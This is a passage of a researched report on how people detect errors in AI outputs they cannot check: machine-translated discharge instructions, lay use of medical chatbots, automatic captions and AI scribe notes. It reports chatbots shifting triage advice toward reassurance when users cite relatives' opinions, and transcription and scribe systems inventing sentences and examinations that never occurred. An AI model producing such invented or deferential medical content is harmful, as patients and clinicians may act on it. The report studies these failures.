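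The choice of measure does not fully explain the difference between the two studies. Ki and colleagues also calculated confidence-weighted accuracy, which rose from 0.188 to 0.388 with backtranslation. On the same scale, Mehandru and colleagues' physicians went from 0.079 to 0.086. Differences in the translations or the people must account for that gap.

The most likely reason is that the return translations showed errors more clearly in Ki and colleagues' study. Its translations were correct except for changes that researchers had made, so a difference between the two English texts usually pointed to one of those changes. The physicians saw unedited machine translations of medical shorthand into Chinese, which differs from English much more than Spanish does. Both good and bad translations probably sounded odd when translated back into English. Real messages are more like the physicians'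 sentences than the edited ones, so Ki and colleagues' results may overstate how well comparison works outside the laboratory.

The stakes differed too. A physician who imagines a patient taking the wrong medicine has good reason to withhold any translation that looks strange, which catches more bad translations but also blocks more good ones. People sharing general advice with a neighbor have less reason to be so strict. The participants faced no real consequences, and no patient or neighbor read the translations, so these experiments can't show how much harm an aid would prevent.

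The most consistent finding is that backtranslation helped people identify consequential errors in both experiments where they could reject a translation. Results for quality estimation were mixed. It improved the physicians' overall score, but its word-by-word form was the weakest aid for the neighbors and did not significantly improve quality in the earlier experiment. Mehandru and colleagues suggest, but did not test, combining the two methods, so that the quality estimate reassures people about good translations and the backtranslation exposes dangerous ones. The combination could fail if people stop comparing the original with the backtranslation once the estimator labels a translation consistent.

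### When a human translator must review the text

American hospitals can't legally leave the most important of these decisions to a physician with an AI aid. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, prohibits discrimination in health programs, including those that receive federal money. In 2024, the Department of Health and Human Services issued a rule under Section 1557 that covers machine translation.

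The rule appears in the federal regulations under the heading *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*. It requires a qualified human translator to review a machine translation if the text is critical to a person's rights, benefits or meaningful access to care, if accuracy is essential, or if the original contains complex, non-literal or technical language. Discharge instructions about antibiotics or seizure medicines seem to meet all three conditions.

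A letter from the HHS Office for Civil Rights, *Language Access Provisions of the Final Rule Implementing Section 1557* (2024), says a qualified translator must have demonstrated proficiency in writing and understanding both languages and be able to handle any specialized vocabulary. Describing oneself as bilingual is not enough. In an emergency, staff may use machine translation first, but a qualified translator must check it as soon as practicable. For text that doesn't require review, the letter says patients should be warned that the translation may contain errors.

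In October 2025, a federal court in Mississippi voided the parts of the rule that extended sex discrimination to cover gender identity, but it left the review requirement in place. HHS announced on June 1, 2026 that it would not enforce the voided provisions but would continue to enforce the other protections, including those against discrimination based on national origin. A notice in the Federal Register (2026) confirms that the rest of the rule remains in force, and the review requirement was still in the federal regulations on July 20, 2026.

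When HHS proposed the rule, it acknowledged that machine translation had become more accurate. According to Slator's *US Health Agency Set to Mandate Machine Translation Post-Editing for 'Critical Text'*, the department also concluded that every study it had reviewed found error rates too high for actual use. Translation software has improved since, so that conclusion may be out of date. But the case for review doesn't depend entirely on that conclusion, because a rare error in a dose can still do serious harm, and a sender who can't read the translation may see no sign of the error.

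The rule's main strength is that it depends on the original text and its purpose, both of which the sender understands. A physician can recognize that a warning about painkillers is medical advice and must be accurate without suspecting an error in the translation. Under the rule, the physician would therefore send that warning to a translator, even though most physicians in the experiment would have given the patient the machine translation. Similarly, the blind survey respondent resolved to confirm medicine instructions with a person every time.

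Human review still depends on the reviewer's attention. Most of the Spanish-speaking translation students who corrected the earthquake advice left its misleading word for "door" in place. A qualified translator should do better, but the rule doesn't measure how many errors reviewers catch. In an emergency, the patient may also act on the translation before a reviewer checks it.

Physicians may also fail to follow the rule. Before it existed, 31% of the physicians in Mehandru and colleagues' experiment said they used Google Translate at least once a month when writing discharge instructions. A physician who needs a translation late at night may be able to get one on a phone in seconds but have to wait until morning for a qualified translator.

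## Patients judging medical advice from chatbots

Patients usually lack the expertise to judge a chatbot's medical advice, though they can feel their own symptoms and the chatbot has only the words they type. By contrast, the physicians who sent translated instructions understood the medicine but couldn't read the translations.

*What's the Difference?* (2026) argues that laypeople have few independent grounds for checking a medical recommendation. Whether the recommendation is right depends on what is wrong with the patient, which perhaps nobody knows yet. Patients can still do some checks themselves, such as taking their temperature, pressing where it hurts, or looking up the suggested illness on a health service's website. They can also wait to see whether they get better, but that is dangerous if the illness is serious.

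The chatbot's answer also depends heavily on what the patient mentions, and someone without medical training may not know which details matter. A blind person's photograph of a label may include details the person didn't know were there, but a message about chest pain contains only what the patient thought worth typing.

### The Oxford trial

The largest published experiment on this problem is reported in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, February 2026). Bean, Payne and colleagues recruited 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom between August and October 2024 and asked them to imagine having a medical problem at home. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema, and agreed on the right level of care for each. The five levels ranged from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other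 doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group that could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, usually the National Health Service (NHS) site. Each person completed up to two scenarios, which gave 600 responses per group. Participants chose a level of care and named every condition they considered relevant to that choice. An answer counted as correct if it included at least one condition from the doctors' list, even if the others were wrong.

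Bean and colleagues also gave the full scenarios directly to the models and asked them the same questions.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model named one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer included one | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |
| Model alone chose the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
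| Participant chose the right level of care | Under 44.2% | Under 44.2% | Under 44.2% |

The models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average, but people using them did so in fewer than 34.5%. The control group did better, with 1.76 times the odds. If people using AI were right about a third of the time, the control group was right about 47% of the time. The control group was also more likely to name one of the serious conditions that the doctors had flagged as urgent.

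The four groups did not differ significantly in how often they chose the right level of care, so a chatbot was about as useful as a search engine for the decision that matters most to a patient's safety. Overall, participants chose correctly 43% of the time, when guessing would have been right 20% of the time. All four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

Participants were role-playing, and it's hard to say which way that biased the results. They could have copied a written description into the chat, which a real patient can't do. But they had no symptoms to check if they got a question from the model that the description didn't cover, and nothing to lose by choosing badly.

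### What users left out

The models named a relevant condition in 95% of cases when given the whole scenario, but in only about 69% when a participant described it. To find out why, Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information. In seven of these, the participant mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked. One participant with the gallstones scenario never said where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

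Small omissions could change the advice. Two participants told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. The scenario was a subarachnoid hemorrhage, a bleed around the brain that needs emergency treatment. Only one of them mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly, and GPT-4o correctly told that person to seek emergency care. It advised the other to lie down in a dark room.

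Bean and colleagues present this as an example of inconsistent answers to similar messages. The first message also left out the sudden onset, which is one of the main signs of such a bleed. But it still contained enough to justify urgent care, because a severe headache with a stiff neck can mean meningitis. The model's reply did not include a question about onset, and it was unsafe even for the symptoms the user had described.

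Some of the gap between 95 and 69 may simply be due to different questions. The researchers explicitly asked the models to name relevant conditions, whereas participants could ask anything. Someone who asks only whether to see a doctor may get good advice that contains no diagnosis. Several participants asked closed questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which narrowed what the model was likely to discuss.

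Other people's opinions can also skew a chatbot's advice if the patient mentions them. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* describes a test of OpenAI's consumer health tool on 60 written cases, each varied in 16 ways. In borderline cases, mentioning that family or friends thought the symptoms were minor shifted the recommendations, mostly toward less urgent care. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) gives the odds ratio for that shift as 11.7, with a wide confidence interval of 3.7 to 36.6. A patient who mentions a spouse's reassurance could therefore get a reassuring answer and mistake it for an independent second opinion, even though the spouse's view had influenced it.

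### Choosing among the model's suggestions

Even when a model had named a relevant condition, many participants left it out of their answer. This second loss was larger than the first and reduced the number of correct cases from about 69 in 100 to fewer than 35.

The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were on the doctors' list. Participants' final answers contained an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were on the list. If participants had chosen at random from the model's suggestions, about 34% of their choices would have been on the list. Their own judgment therefore raised that share by less than five percentage points.

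These averages also allow a rough estimate of how well participants rejected wrong suggestions. In 100 conversations, the models would suggest about 75 relevant conditions and 146 others, and participants would list about 51 relevant ones and 82 others. If everything they listed came from the model, they dropped 44% of the wrong suggestions but also 32% of the right ones. That is a signal detection sensitivity of about 0.3, compared with about 1.6 for the blind users checking groceries. Even 0.3 may be too high, because Bean and colleagues separately report an average of about 0.44 relevant conditions per response for people using AI, not the 0.51 used here. With that figure, participants did no better than chance.

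The estimate has other weaknesses. Participants could list conditions they had thought of themselves, and leaving a condition out isn't quite the same as judging it wrong. A suggestion that wasn't on the doctors' list may also have been reasonable to mention, because doctors routinely consider several explanations that turn out to be false.

Participants would have scored better in the trial by trusting the models more. Someone who copied down every condition the model mentioned would have been correct in 66% to 73% of cases, about twice the actual rate. The scoring ignored wrong guesses, and a patient with a list of five illnesses still has to decide what to do, so this result doesn't mean that patients should believe everything a chatbot suggests. It does show that participants mostly failed by discarding good suggestions, which differs from the overreliance seen when people accept a wrong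 translation.

### Checks that patients tried

One participant deliberately withheld information and later used it to test the conditions that the model suggested. This is a clever check, because a suggested illness becomes more credible if it also explains the symptom the patient withheld. But the patient may withhold a fact that would have changed the advice, such as how suddenly a headache began.

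Participants could also recognize some misunderstandings. In one conversation about kidney stones, Llama 3 misinterpreted the symptoms at first, but the user redirected it and reached the right conclusion. Another model recommended calling part of an American phone number and then "Triple Zero," the Australian emergency number. A British reader could easily see that something was wrong without knowing any medicine. Other participants relied on weaker signs, and one noted that "the AI seemed pretty confident."

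Participants tended to be more confident when they had chosen the right level of care. Their satisfaction was a less reliable sign that they had chosen correctly. People who had used GPT-4o were more willing than the control group to recommend language models for medical purposes, even though their choices were no better.

The control group may have done better at naming conditions because a page on the NHS website stays the same however the reader describes their symptoms. It lists symptoms the reader might not have thought to mention, so they can compare the whole list with their own case. The trial didn't test this explanation, and the control group also drew on what they already knew about common illnesses.

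Bean and colleagues replaced the human participants with GPT-4o, which played a patient with no medical knowledge. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than people did, and they did poorly on different scenarios than people did. Tests that replace the human overseer with a model can therefore greatly overestimate what people will catch.

### Lay ratings of accurate and inaccurate answers

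The Oxford trial measured decisions but didn't ask people to judge whether particular answers were right. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) came closer to this in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*. They collected 150 medical questions and doctors' replies from HealthTap, an online service, and had GPT-3 answer the same questions. Four physicians rated each AI answer as accurate, possibly accurate or inaccurate. The researchers classed 56% of the AI answers as high accuracy and the other 44%, for which most ratings were "possibly accurate" or "inaccurate", as low accuracy.

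The researchers then ran three experiments with about 100 people each, using 30 answers of each kind. In the first, people guessed whether a doctor or an AI wrote each answer and were right about half the time, no better than chance. In the second, 96 people rated ten answers each without being told who wrote them. The ratings below run from 1 to 5, except in the first row.

| | Doctors' answers | Accurate AI answers | Inaccurate AI answers |
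|---|---|---|---|
| Judged valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthy | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Complete and satisfactory | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| Would follow the advice | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
| Would look for more information | 3.94 | 3.65 | 3.88 |
| Would seek medical attention | 3.42 | 3.56 | 3.66 |

If we treat "not valid" as a judgment that an answer is wrong, people rejected 13% of the inaccurate AI answers and 5% of the accurate ones. If they rejected answers at those rates across all 150 AI answers, 44% of which were inaccurate, about 42% of the answers they accepted would be inaccurate. They rejected doctors' answers more often than inaccurate AI answers, although the difference was not statistically significant.

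The doctors' answers were often terse and badly punctuated, and people said they were harder to understand. One patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix air trapped under the skin. The doctor wrote "No" and explained that the usual cause is a collapsed lung, which needs a drain. GPT-3 answered that the surgery might help but that this was "not guaranteed," and a layperson could easily mistake that caution for expertise.

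The physicians' ratings are an imperfect measure of accuracy. The physicians who sorted the answers knew that an AI had written them, and physicians who knew the source rated AI answers lower than doctors' answers. Six other physicians who didn't know the source found no significant difference in accuracy. Some answers in the low-accuracy group may therefore have been more accurate than their label suggests, which would make the laypeople's approval more reasonable.

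In the third experiment, people saw answers labeled, sometimes falsely, as coming from a doctor, an AI, or a doctor assisted by AI. They found accurate AI answers more trustworthy with the doctor label, but the label made no significant difference to their trust in inaccurate ones.

Shekar and colleagues measured trust and intended action rather than behavior, by asking people to imagine themselves as the patient and rate answers to strangers' questions. Their intentions to follow the advice, look for more information or seek medical attention did not differ significantly among the three kinds of answer. Some of those intentions are also protective, since a person who sees a doctor after getting a bad answer may well learn that it was bad. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review, found that research on symptom checking also relied largely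 on intentions rather than observed behavior. In some of the experiments it covers, people were less willing to follow a chatbot's advice than a physician's, which suggests that hiding the source, as Shekar and colleagues did in their second experiment, affects how people respond.

GPT-3 is obsolete, but a smaller study of later models suggests the same. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians and ten laypeople rated answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to questions worded as a patient would ask them. The physicians' ratings differed clearly between the models on accuracy, completeness and potential harm, while the laypeople rated all three models favorably. With only ten laypeople, the study could have missed a modest ability to tell the models apart.

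### The man who replaced salt with bromide

Illingworth's *A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet* recounts a published medical case in which a patient was harmed by acting on an unchecked answer. A 60-year-old man decided to remove chloride from his diet after reading that table salt was bad for him. He read on ChatGPT that bromide could replace chloride, and ate sodium bromide instead of salt for three months. He then went to an emergency department convinced that his neighbor was poisoning him. Within a day he was hallucinating and tried to escape, and doctors held him under a psychiatric order. He spent three weeks in the hospital. His blood contained 1,700 milligrams of bromide per liter, while the upper limit of the normal range is 7.3.

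The man had studied nutrition at college, which made the experiment seem reasonable to him but didn't equip him to recognize the danger. Similarly, knowing a little Spanish didn't help museum visitors spot a mistranslation. His symptoms eventually gave him evidence independent of the chatbot, but the poisoning also affected his judgment, and he blamed the wrong source.

One case proves that this kind of harm can happen, but not how often, because nobody knows how many people asked similar questions and got good advice, or got bad advice and ignored it. Without the full conversation, we also can't tell whether the model gave dangerous dietary advice or answered a chemistry question that didn't mention eating, because bromide can replace chloride for some purposes, such as disinfecting a hot tub.

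In October 2026, Illingworth asked four chatbots the man's question and five common health questions, and none repeated the mistake. Illingworth thought the remaining problem was what the answers left out. A patient is less likely to notice a missing warning than a strange instruction, just as blind users had trouble noticing what a description omitted.

### Chatbots that ask questions first

Patients may not know which symptoms matter, but developers can instruct a chatbot to ask about them, as doctors do when they take a history.

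In July 2026, Hua and colleagues tested three models on four cases that opened with vague messages, such as "leg sore maybe pulled it." The patient in that case had a swollen calf after a long journey and used hormonal contraception, which together suggest a blood clot. In nine of 12 first replies, models without special instructions gave home care advice before the patient had answered any questions. For the sore leg, all three suggested treatments for a strained muscle before asking about clot risk. When the patient opened with "chest hurt," all three began with emergency warnings and questions. The models therefore handled the alarming message better than the ones that sounded harmless.

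A short instruction to ask the most important questions first removed the early advice from all 12 first replies. But it didn't ensure that the models asked the right questions. In another case, the patient was vomiting and suspected food poisoning but had diabetes and had skipped an insulin dose. None of the three models asked about chronic illness or medication in its first reply without the instruction, and only one did with it. When the patient stated an unsafe plan, such as sleeping it off, the models corrected it eight of nine times without the instruction and all nine times with it.

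Each of those tests used a scripted or simulated patient. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) studied people with real symptoms on a much larger scale. Google researchers offered a chatbot through the Fitbit app between June 2025 and April 2026 and randomly assigned each of its 13,917 users to one of five versions. In the basic version, the user led the conversation, as in most consumer chatbots. In two others, the model worked through standard medical history questions, and in the last two, it chose its own questions.

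The researchers checked the results against diagnoses that 1,228 participants said they had received from a health professional. A panel of physicians examined 517 of these cases in detail. The model was counted as correct if its top five suggestions included the right diagnosis. It was correct in 77.5% of conversations with standard questions and 72.1% of those in which it chose the questions, a difference that wasn't significant. All four interviewing versions beat the basic one, by an average of about 28%. If that is a relative improvement, the basic version was correct about 59% of the time.

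The model also did better than physicians who read the same conversations, with about 2.6 times their odds of including the right diagnosis in its list. Physicians who compared three lists for each patient, without knowing who had written them, ranked the model's list first more than half the time, when chance would have been a third. When the physicians making diagnoses felt confident, they were about as accurate as the model. The model's advantage came from the cases where they felt unsure.

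This is strong evidence that a better interview can fix much of the first failure in the Oxford trial, and it comes from patients who could feel their symptoms. The comparison with physicians is less decisive, because the physicians had only the transcript and couldn't ask their own questions or examine anyone. The reference diagnoses also came from the patients' reports, and patients who already had a diagnosis may have described their illness to fit it.

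Breda and colleagues measured the accuracy of the model's list of diagnoses, but not how well people used it. The Oxford trial found that people made poor use of accurate suggestions. Even if a list of five possible diagnoses includes the right one three times in four, the patient still has to decide which to take seriously and whether to see a doctor.

Patients seem willing to answer questions. In a small Google study, *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), eight of ten participants preferred a chatbot that asked questions for four turns before answering over one that answered immediately. The questions were less useful to participants who wanted help managing a condition. The team therefore turned to designs that answer immediately while also asking questions, which brings back the risk that a patient will stop reading at the reassuring part.

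### Other trials and newer systems

Some research has found that patients choose better after using AI. Xi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment*, summarizes work by Cotte and colleagues, who tracked what patients intended to do and what care they sought after using an AI symptom checker. Patients became less uncertain and used health services more appropriately. Actual care is a much better outcome to measure than stated trust. However, the result concerns a dedicated symptom checker, and those tools vary widely in quality. A review of 19 studies, *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* (2025), found that some were right about the level of care needed in fewer than 12% of cases and others in about 90%.

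Tests of newer chatbots give conflicting results, partly because researchers disagree about how to run them. The test of ChatGPT Health found the tool recommended too little urgency in 52% of emergencies. Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026), in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, object that the test made the model choose from four lettered options and discouraged it from asking questions. They ran 17 scenarios on five models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, in that format and as messages a patient might write, and they attribute the failures to the format. Advisory Board (2026) reports that OpenAI made a similar complaint, saying it designed the tool for conversations with follow-up questions. The objection is fair with regard to the model's ability, but the Oxford participants were also free to have a conversation, and many still gave incomplete information.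 Neither of the two newer tests included patients, so neither can show whether a person would have noticed bad advice.

When patients have used chatbots in clinics, professionals have usually reviewed the AI's work before a final decision. In a study at one hospital, a Google chatbot took medical histories from 98 patients while physicians watched every conversation. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that the physicians never had to stop a conversation for safety reasons, though they corrected or added to as many as six. This is encouraging, but with only 98 conversations, the true rate of such stops could still be as high as about 3%. The study had no comparison group and did not test whether patients would have caught the problems the physicians did.

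Another trial, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, randomly assigned patients to use a chatbot alone, with help from staff, or not at all before seeing a specialist. Its main outcomes were the length of the consultation, the coordination of care and the ease of communication. The specialist could correct a mistake before it did any harm, so the trial provides little evidence about patients who have nobody else to ask.

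A Chinese trial comes closer to measuring what patients gain or lose by relying on a chatbot. Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China* enrolled 6,360 people and finished in July 2025, but its registry entry contains no results. According to the copy of that entry on Syfrah (2025), participants read a short case, recorded their own diagnosis and choice of care, then used either DeepSeek or a search engine and answered again. The Oxford trial recorded only final answers, so it couldn't show how many people were right before they asked. With answers from before and after, researchers can count how often people corrected a mistake after using the AI and how often they abandoned a good decision.

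## Transcripts and captions when the sound cannot be heard

Someone who doubts a transcript may have nothing to check it against, whereas a patient who doubts a chatbot's advice can see a doctor. Deaf and hard-of-hearing people read automatic captions of speech that they can't hear, or can hear only in part, though other people in the room can hear it. Doctors sign notes that software wrote from a conversation, sometimes after the recording has been deleted and nobody can listen to it again.

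### How software writes sentences that nobody said

Speech recognition software can get a word wrong, for example by writing "orchestra violence" for "orchestra violins." A reader can often work out what the speaker meant. But some systems also write whole sentences that match nothing in the audio, and these are much harder to recognize as errors.

Whisper, a speech recognition model that OpenAI released in 2022, uses an encoder to convert sound into numbers and a decoder to write the transcript piece by piece from those numbers and the text so far. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) describes the decoder as a language model guided by sound. When speech is clear, the sound largely determines the next word. During silence or background noise, the decoder relies mostly on which words usually follow each other, so it may write a fluent sentence that nobody said.

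Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Careless Whisper*, measured how often Whisper invented text. They divided nearly 40 hours of interviews with 437 people, some of whom had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, into 13,140 segments averaging ten seconds each. They ran the segments through Whisper in April 2023 and again in May. Invented text tended to change from one run to the next, so they checked by hand the segments whose two transcripts differed.

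The study found invented text in 187 segments, or 1.4%. This is probably an undercount, because the method missed any invention that was the same in both runs. In one segment, the speaker said only "pick the bread and peanut butter." Whisper added an instruction about softened butter in the first run and one about egg wash in the second. Either would seem normal to someone reading a recipe.

Of the 312 transcripts with invented text, 38% contained text the researchers considered harmful. Some described violence, some added names, family relationships or illnesses, and some imitated broadcasters or websites, for example by thanking people for watching.

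At a rate of 1.4% per ten-second segment, the transcript of a 15-minute conversation would have about a 72% chance of containing at least one invented passage, if every segment carried the same independent risk. This helps explain why a researcher interviewed by the Associated Press found invented passages in eight of every ten transcripts of public meetings.

Pauses seemed to raise the risk of invented text. Silence or very faint speech made up 41% of the audio from people with aphasia, and Whisper invented text in 1.7% of their segments. In the comparison group, the figures were 15% and 1.2%. But within each group, the segments with invented text contained only slightly more silence than the others, so pauses alone were a poor guide to which transcripts were wrong.

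### Newer systems

When Koenecke and colleagues retested the 187 segments in December 2023, Whisper still invented text in only 12. They found no invented text when they ran the same segments through services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and RevAI, and concluded that the problem was then specific to OpenAI. However, they had chosen those segments because Whisper had failed on them, and other systems might fail on different ones.

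Later research shows that other systems do invent text. In *HALAS* (2026), Barański, Jasiński and colleagues tested four versions of Whisper and three Nvidia models on recordings of company earnings calls. Professional annotators listened to 3,611 short clips and marked any transcribed words that didn't correspond to the sound. They found such words in 21.4% to 43.8% of clips for the Whisper versions and 30.4% to 33.7% for the Nvidia models. These rates are so high because the researchers picked the clips on which the models' transcripts disagreed most. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) reports that three other systems, Qwen3-ASR, FunASR and Seed-ASR, wrote text for 25% to 29% of recordings that contained only noise.

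Developers can train a model to produce no text more often, but it may then omit real speech. Zolkepli compared Whisper large-v3, which is still widely used, with a version tuned for Malay on data that included audio without speech.

| | Whisper large-v3 | Malay version |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote words for silent clips | 61.9% | 16.7% |
| Wrote words for music | 97.0% | 31.0% |
| Wrote words for other sounds without speech | 89.9% | 9.3% |
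| Recovered phrases that someone really spoke | 69.8% | 41.1% |

Part of the loss in the last row probably comes from specializing in Malay, since the test phrases came from many languages. Zolkepli got a better result by also training a model on recordings of people actually speaking the phrases that Whisper tends to invent. The best version wrote words for only 2.4% of silent clips and recovered 82.7% of spoken phrases.

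These newer figures cannot be compared directly with the 1.4% from 2023, because the newer tests used silence, noise or unusually difficult speech. Caption apps may also filter out silence before the model processes the audio. The results show that widely used models still invent text, but not how often a person reading ordinary captions today will encounter it.

### How deaf readers can check captions

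Whisper-based software also produces captions for deaf and hard-of-hearing people. Christian Vogler, who is deaf and directs the Technology Access Program at Gallaudet University, said they have no way to identify fabrications "hidden amongst all this other text" (Burke and Schellmann, 2024, *Researchers say an AI-powered transcription tool used in hospitals invents things*).

Barański and colleagues' results support Vogler's point about the text itself. They tested whether perplexity, a measure of how improbable a passage is under a language model, could separate transcripts with invented words from those without. It scored at most 0.62, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A person following the conversation might do better, since the language model was old and had no access to the rest of the call, but invented words often look as natural as real ones.

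Context helps a reader notice some invented phrases. A sentence thanking viewers for watching is plainly out of place in a transcript from a doctor's office, but a reader would have little reason to question an extra "okay" or "thank you". Those two were among 13 phrases that all seven models in *HALAS* invented.

A deaf person who can see the speaker can check captions better by watching the speaker's lips. If captions continue after the lips have stopped moving, the software may be adding words that nobody said, and if the lips move but no caption appears, it may be leaving something out. This check doesn't depend on the microphone, so noise that causes caption errors need not affect it. But captions lag behind speech, people turn away, and nobody can watch a face and read a screen at the same moment. Lip movements are also ambiguous, since "pat," "bat" and "mat" look nearly the same.

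Hearing companions can confirm what someone said, much as sighted people can check an image description. *EvolveCaptions* (2025) builds this help into the software by letting people in a conversation improve the captions together. But a companion has to be present and reading the captions. A hearing person who is listening has no reason to read them and may never learn that they are wrong.

### Marking uncertain words

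Captioning software can mark the words to which it assigns the lowest confidence, so readers know when to ask for a repetition. *Tailored Real-time AR Captioning Interface for Enhancing Learning Experience* (2025) cites a 2017 experiment by Berke and colleagues in which users preferred italics, underlining, or bold yellow text. The deaf and hard-of-hearing students who helped design the paper's interface preferred red squiggly lines, which they knew from word processors.

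Those results show what people liked but don't measure how many errors they caught. Marking words could help someone who would otherwise accept a wrong one, but it could also distract from the conversation or prompt questions about words that were right. Highlighting similarly led people to request too many retranslations in the experiment by Han and colleagues. Asking a speaker to repeat something also has drawbacks, especially in a lecture.

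Markings also depend on software that can detect its own errors. The best of Barański and colleagues' detectors examined Whisper's internal numbers and identified 58.5% of the clips that contained invented text. Its published accuracy and precision imply that it also wrongly flagged about 9% of the other clips. Nearly half of the clips it flagged contained no invented text. It flagged whole clips, so it couldn't show readers which words to doubt.

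We have no error detection rate for deaf or hard-of-hearing people reading captions, with or without markings, to compare with the 49% for blind people checking groceries. A comprehension test would not measure error detection, because someone can fully understand a sentence that was never spoken.

### Sound alerts

Other apps listen for doorbells, alarms or running water and send an alert to a phone or watch. A deaf user can check a doorbell alert by going to the door, but if the app misses the bell, nothing prompts the user to look. False alerts are therefore easier to discover than missed sounds, although a missed smoke alarm is much more dangerous than a false doorbell alert.

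*ProtoSound* (2022) describes an app that learns a new sound from five one-second recordings. The researchers had 19 people test it in everyday surroundings and mark each result correct or incorrect. They chose only hearing people, who could reliably judge whether the app was right. That was a sensible way to measure the app's accuracy, but it doesn't show how many errors deaf users would catch.

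The same difficulty affects systems that learn from their users. *UbiHearo* (2026) cites AdaptiveSound, by Do, Dang and colleagues, which uses a feedback loop to improve sound recognition for deaf and hard-of-hearing people. Users can correct errors they discover by sight, touch or asking someone, but they can't report a missed sound they never learn about. The software may then improve mainly on the errors that are easiest to notice.

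### Medical notes without a recording

An AI scribe drafts a note for the patient's record from the audio of a medical consultation. It usually transcribes the conversation first and then condenses the transcript into a note, and mistakes can enter at either step.

Burke and Schellmann reported in October 2024 that Nabla's medical transcription tool, which is based on Whisper, erased the original audio. Nabla's chief technology officer, Martin Raison, said the company did so for "data safety reasons." Over 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems had started using the tool, and Nabla estimated that it had transcribed seven million visits. The company said it knew Whisper could invent text and was addressing the problem. It required medical staff to edit and approve the notes.

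Deleting recordings protects patients from leaks and from other uses of what they said in private, but it also makes the notes harder to check. William Saunders, a former OpenAI engineer, told the reporters that "you can't catch errors if you take away the ground truth." A clinician who remembers the visit can still catch some errors, but someone auditing the notes later cannot, so nobody can now count how many notes from those visits contained invented text.

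Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, avoided this problem by using consultations that already had transcripts. They put 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes, which produced 565 notes. One AI model searched the notes for errors, then that model and a second one from another company each tried to refute every important error. At least one error survived in 31.3% of the notes. Two physicians checked samples of the surviving errors without knowing the models' verdicts and agreed with 32 of 33.

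Two of the three products recorded a physical examination in their notes of some telephone consultations. During one call, the clinician said that they would normally examine the patient but couldn't. The note still contained an examination section describing the patient's rash.

The 31.3% depends heavily on what counts as an error. When the researchers replaced the strict instruction to refute errors with a lenient one, the same model confirmed 79.0% of suspected errors, up from 9.3%. Between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes contained an error, depending on the standard. The products also had no access to patient records, which might have prevented them from inventing identities and dates. Excluding those errors lowers the rate from 31.3% to 24.8%. All of these rates are for drafts that a clinician had not yet edited.

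### What clinicians catch

Official guidance relies on clinicians to correct these drafts. *Regulating the drafting fiction*, an analysis of such guidance, quotes an Australian document telling clinicians to confirm that the information is "true, accurate, and complete." To confirm that a note is complete, a clinician has to remember what was said and notice what is missing.

*Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) gives the clearest measurement of what clinicians catch, though it covers discharge documents rather than transcripts. In a trial in a children's emergency department, a language model drafted these documents from written records, and clinicians edited 48 of the 58 drafts before signing them.

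| Error in the AI draft | Number | Corrected | Remained | Share corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additions that the record did not support | 22 | 18 | 4 | 82% |
| Abbreviations expanded wrongly | 22 | 6 | 16 | 27% |
| Both | 44 | 24 | 20 | 55% |

An unsupported addition can stand out because the clinician knows that it didn't happen. A wrongly expanded abbreviation is easier to miss. "MS" can stand for multiple sclerosis, mitral stenosis or morphine sulfate, all of which are normal phrases in a medical document. Most of the errors remained even though the clinicians could have checked the abbreviations against the patient's record, so keeping the evidence doesn't ensure that anyone checks it.

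The percentages only approximate detection rates, because clinicians may have deleted some additions to shorten the text without realizing they were false, and we don't know how often they removed correct statements. The numbers are also small, but if the errors were independent, chance could not plausibly explain such a large difference between the two kinds of error. None of the remaining discrepancies in the physicians' records was rated seriously consequential.

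Comparable detection rates don't seem to exist for notes that AI scribes write from conversations. *From authoring to editing* (Raka, Van Deusen and Wiberg, 2026) points out that safe use depends on clinicians reviewing the notes and being able to find errors, and that published research establishes neither. The paper proposes training in which clinicians review notes with planted errors and compare their confidence with the number they caught. This training would also provide the missing detection rates.

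Clinicians' edits are better documented. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* examined notes from 200 visits and found frequent edits to orders for tests and procedures, symptoms, prescriptions and diagnoses. Some edits corrected facts and others added detail or reorganized the text, but a count of edits leaves out any errors that clinicians didn't correct.

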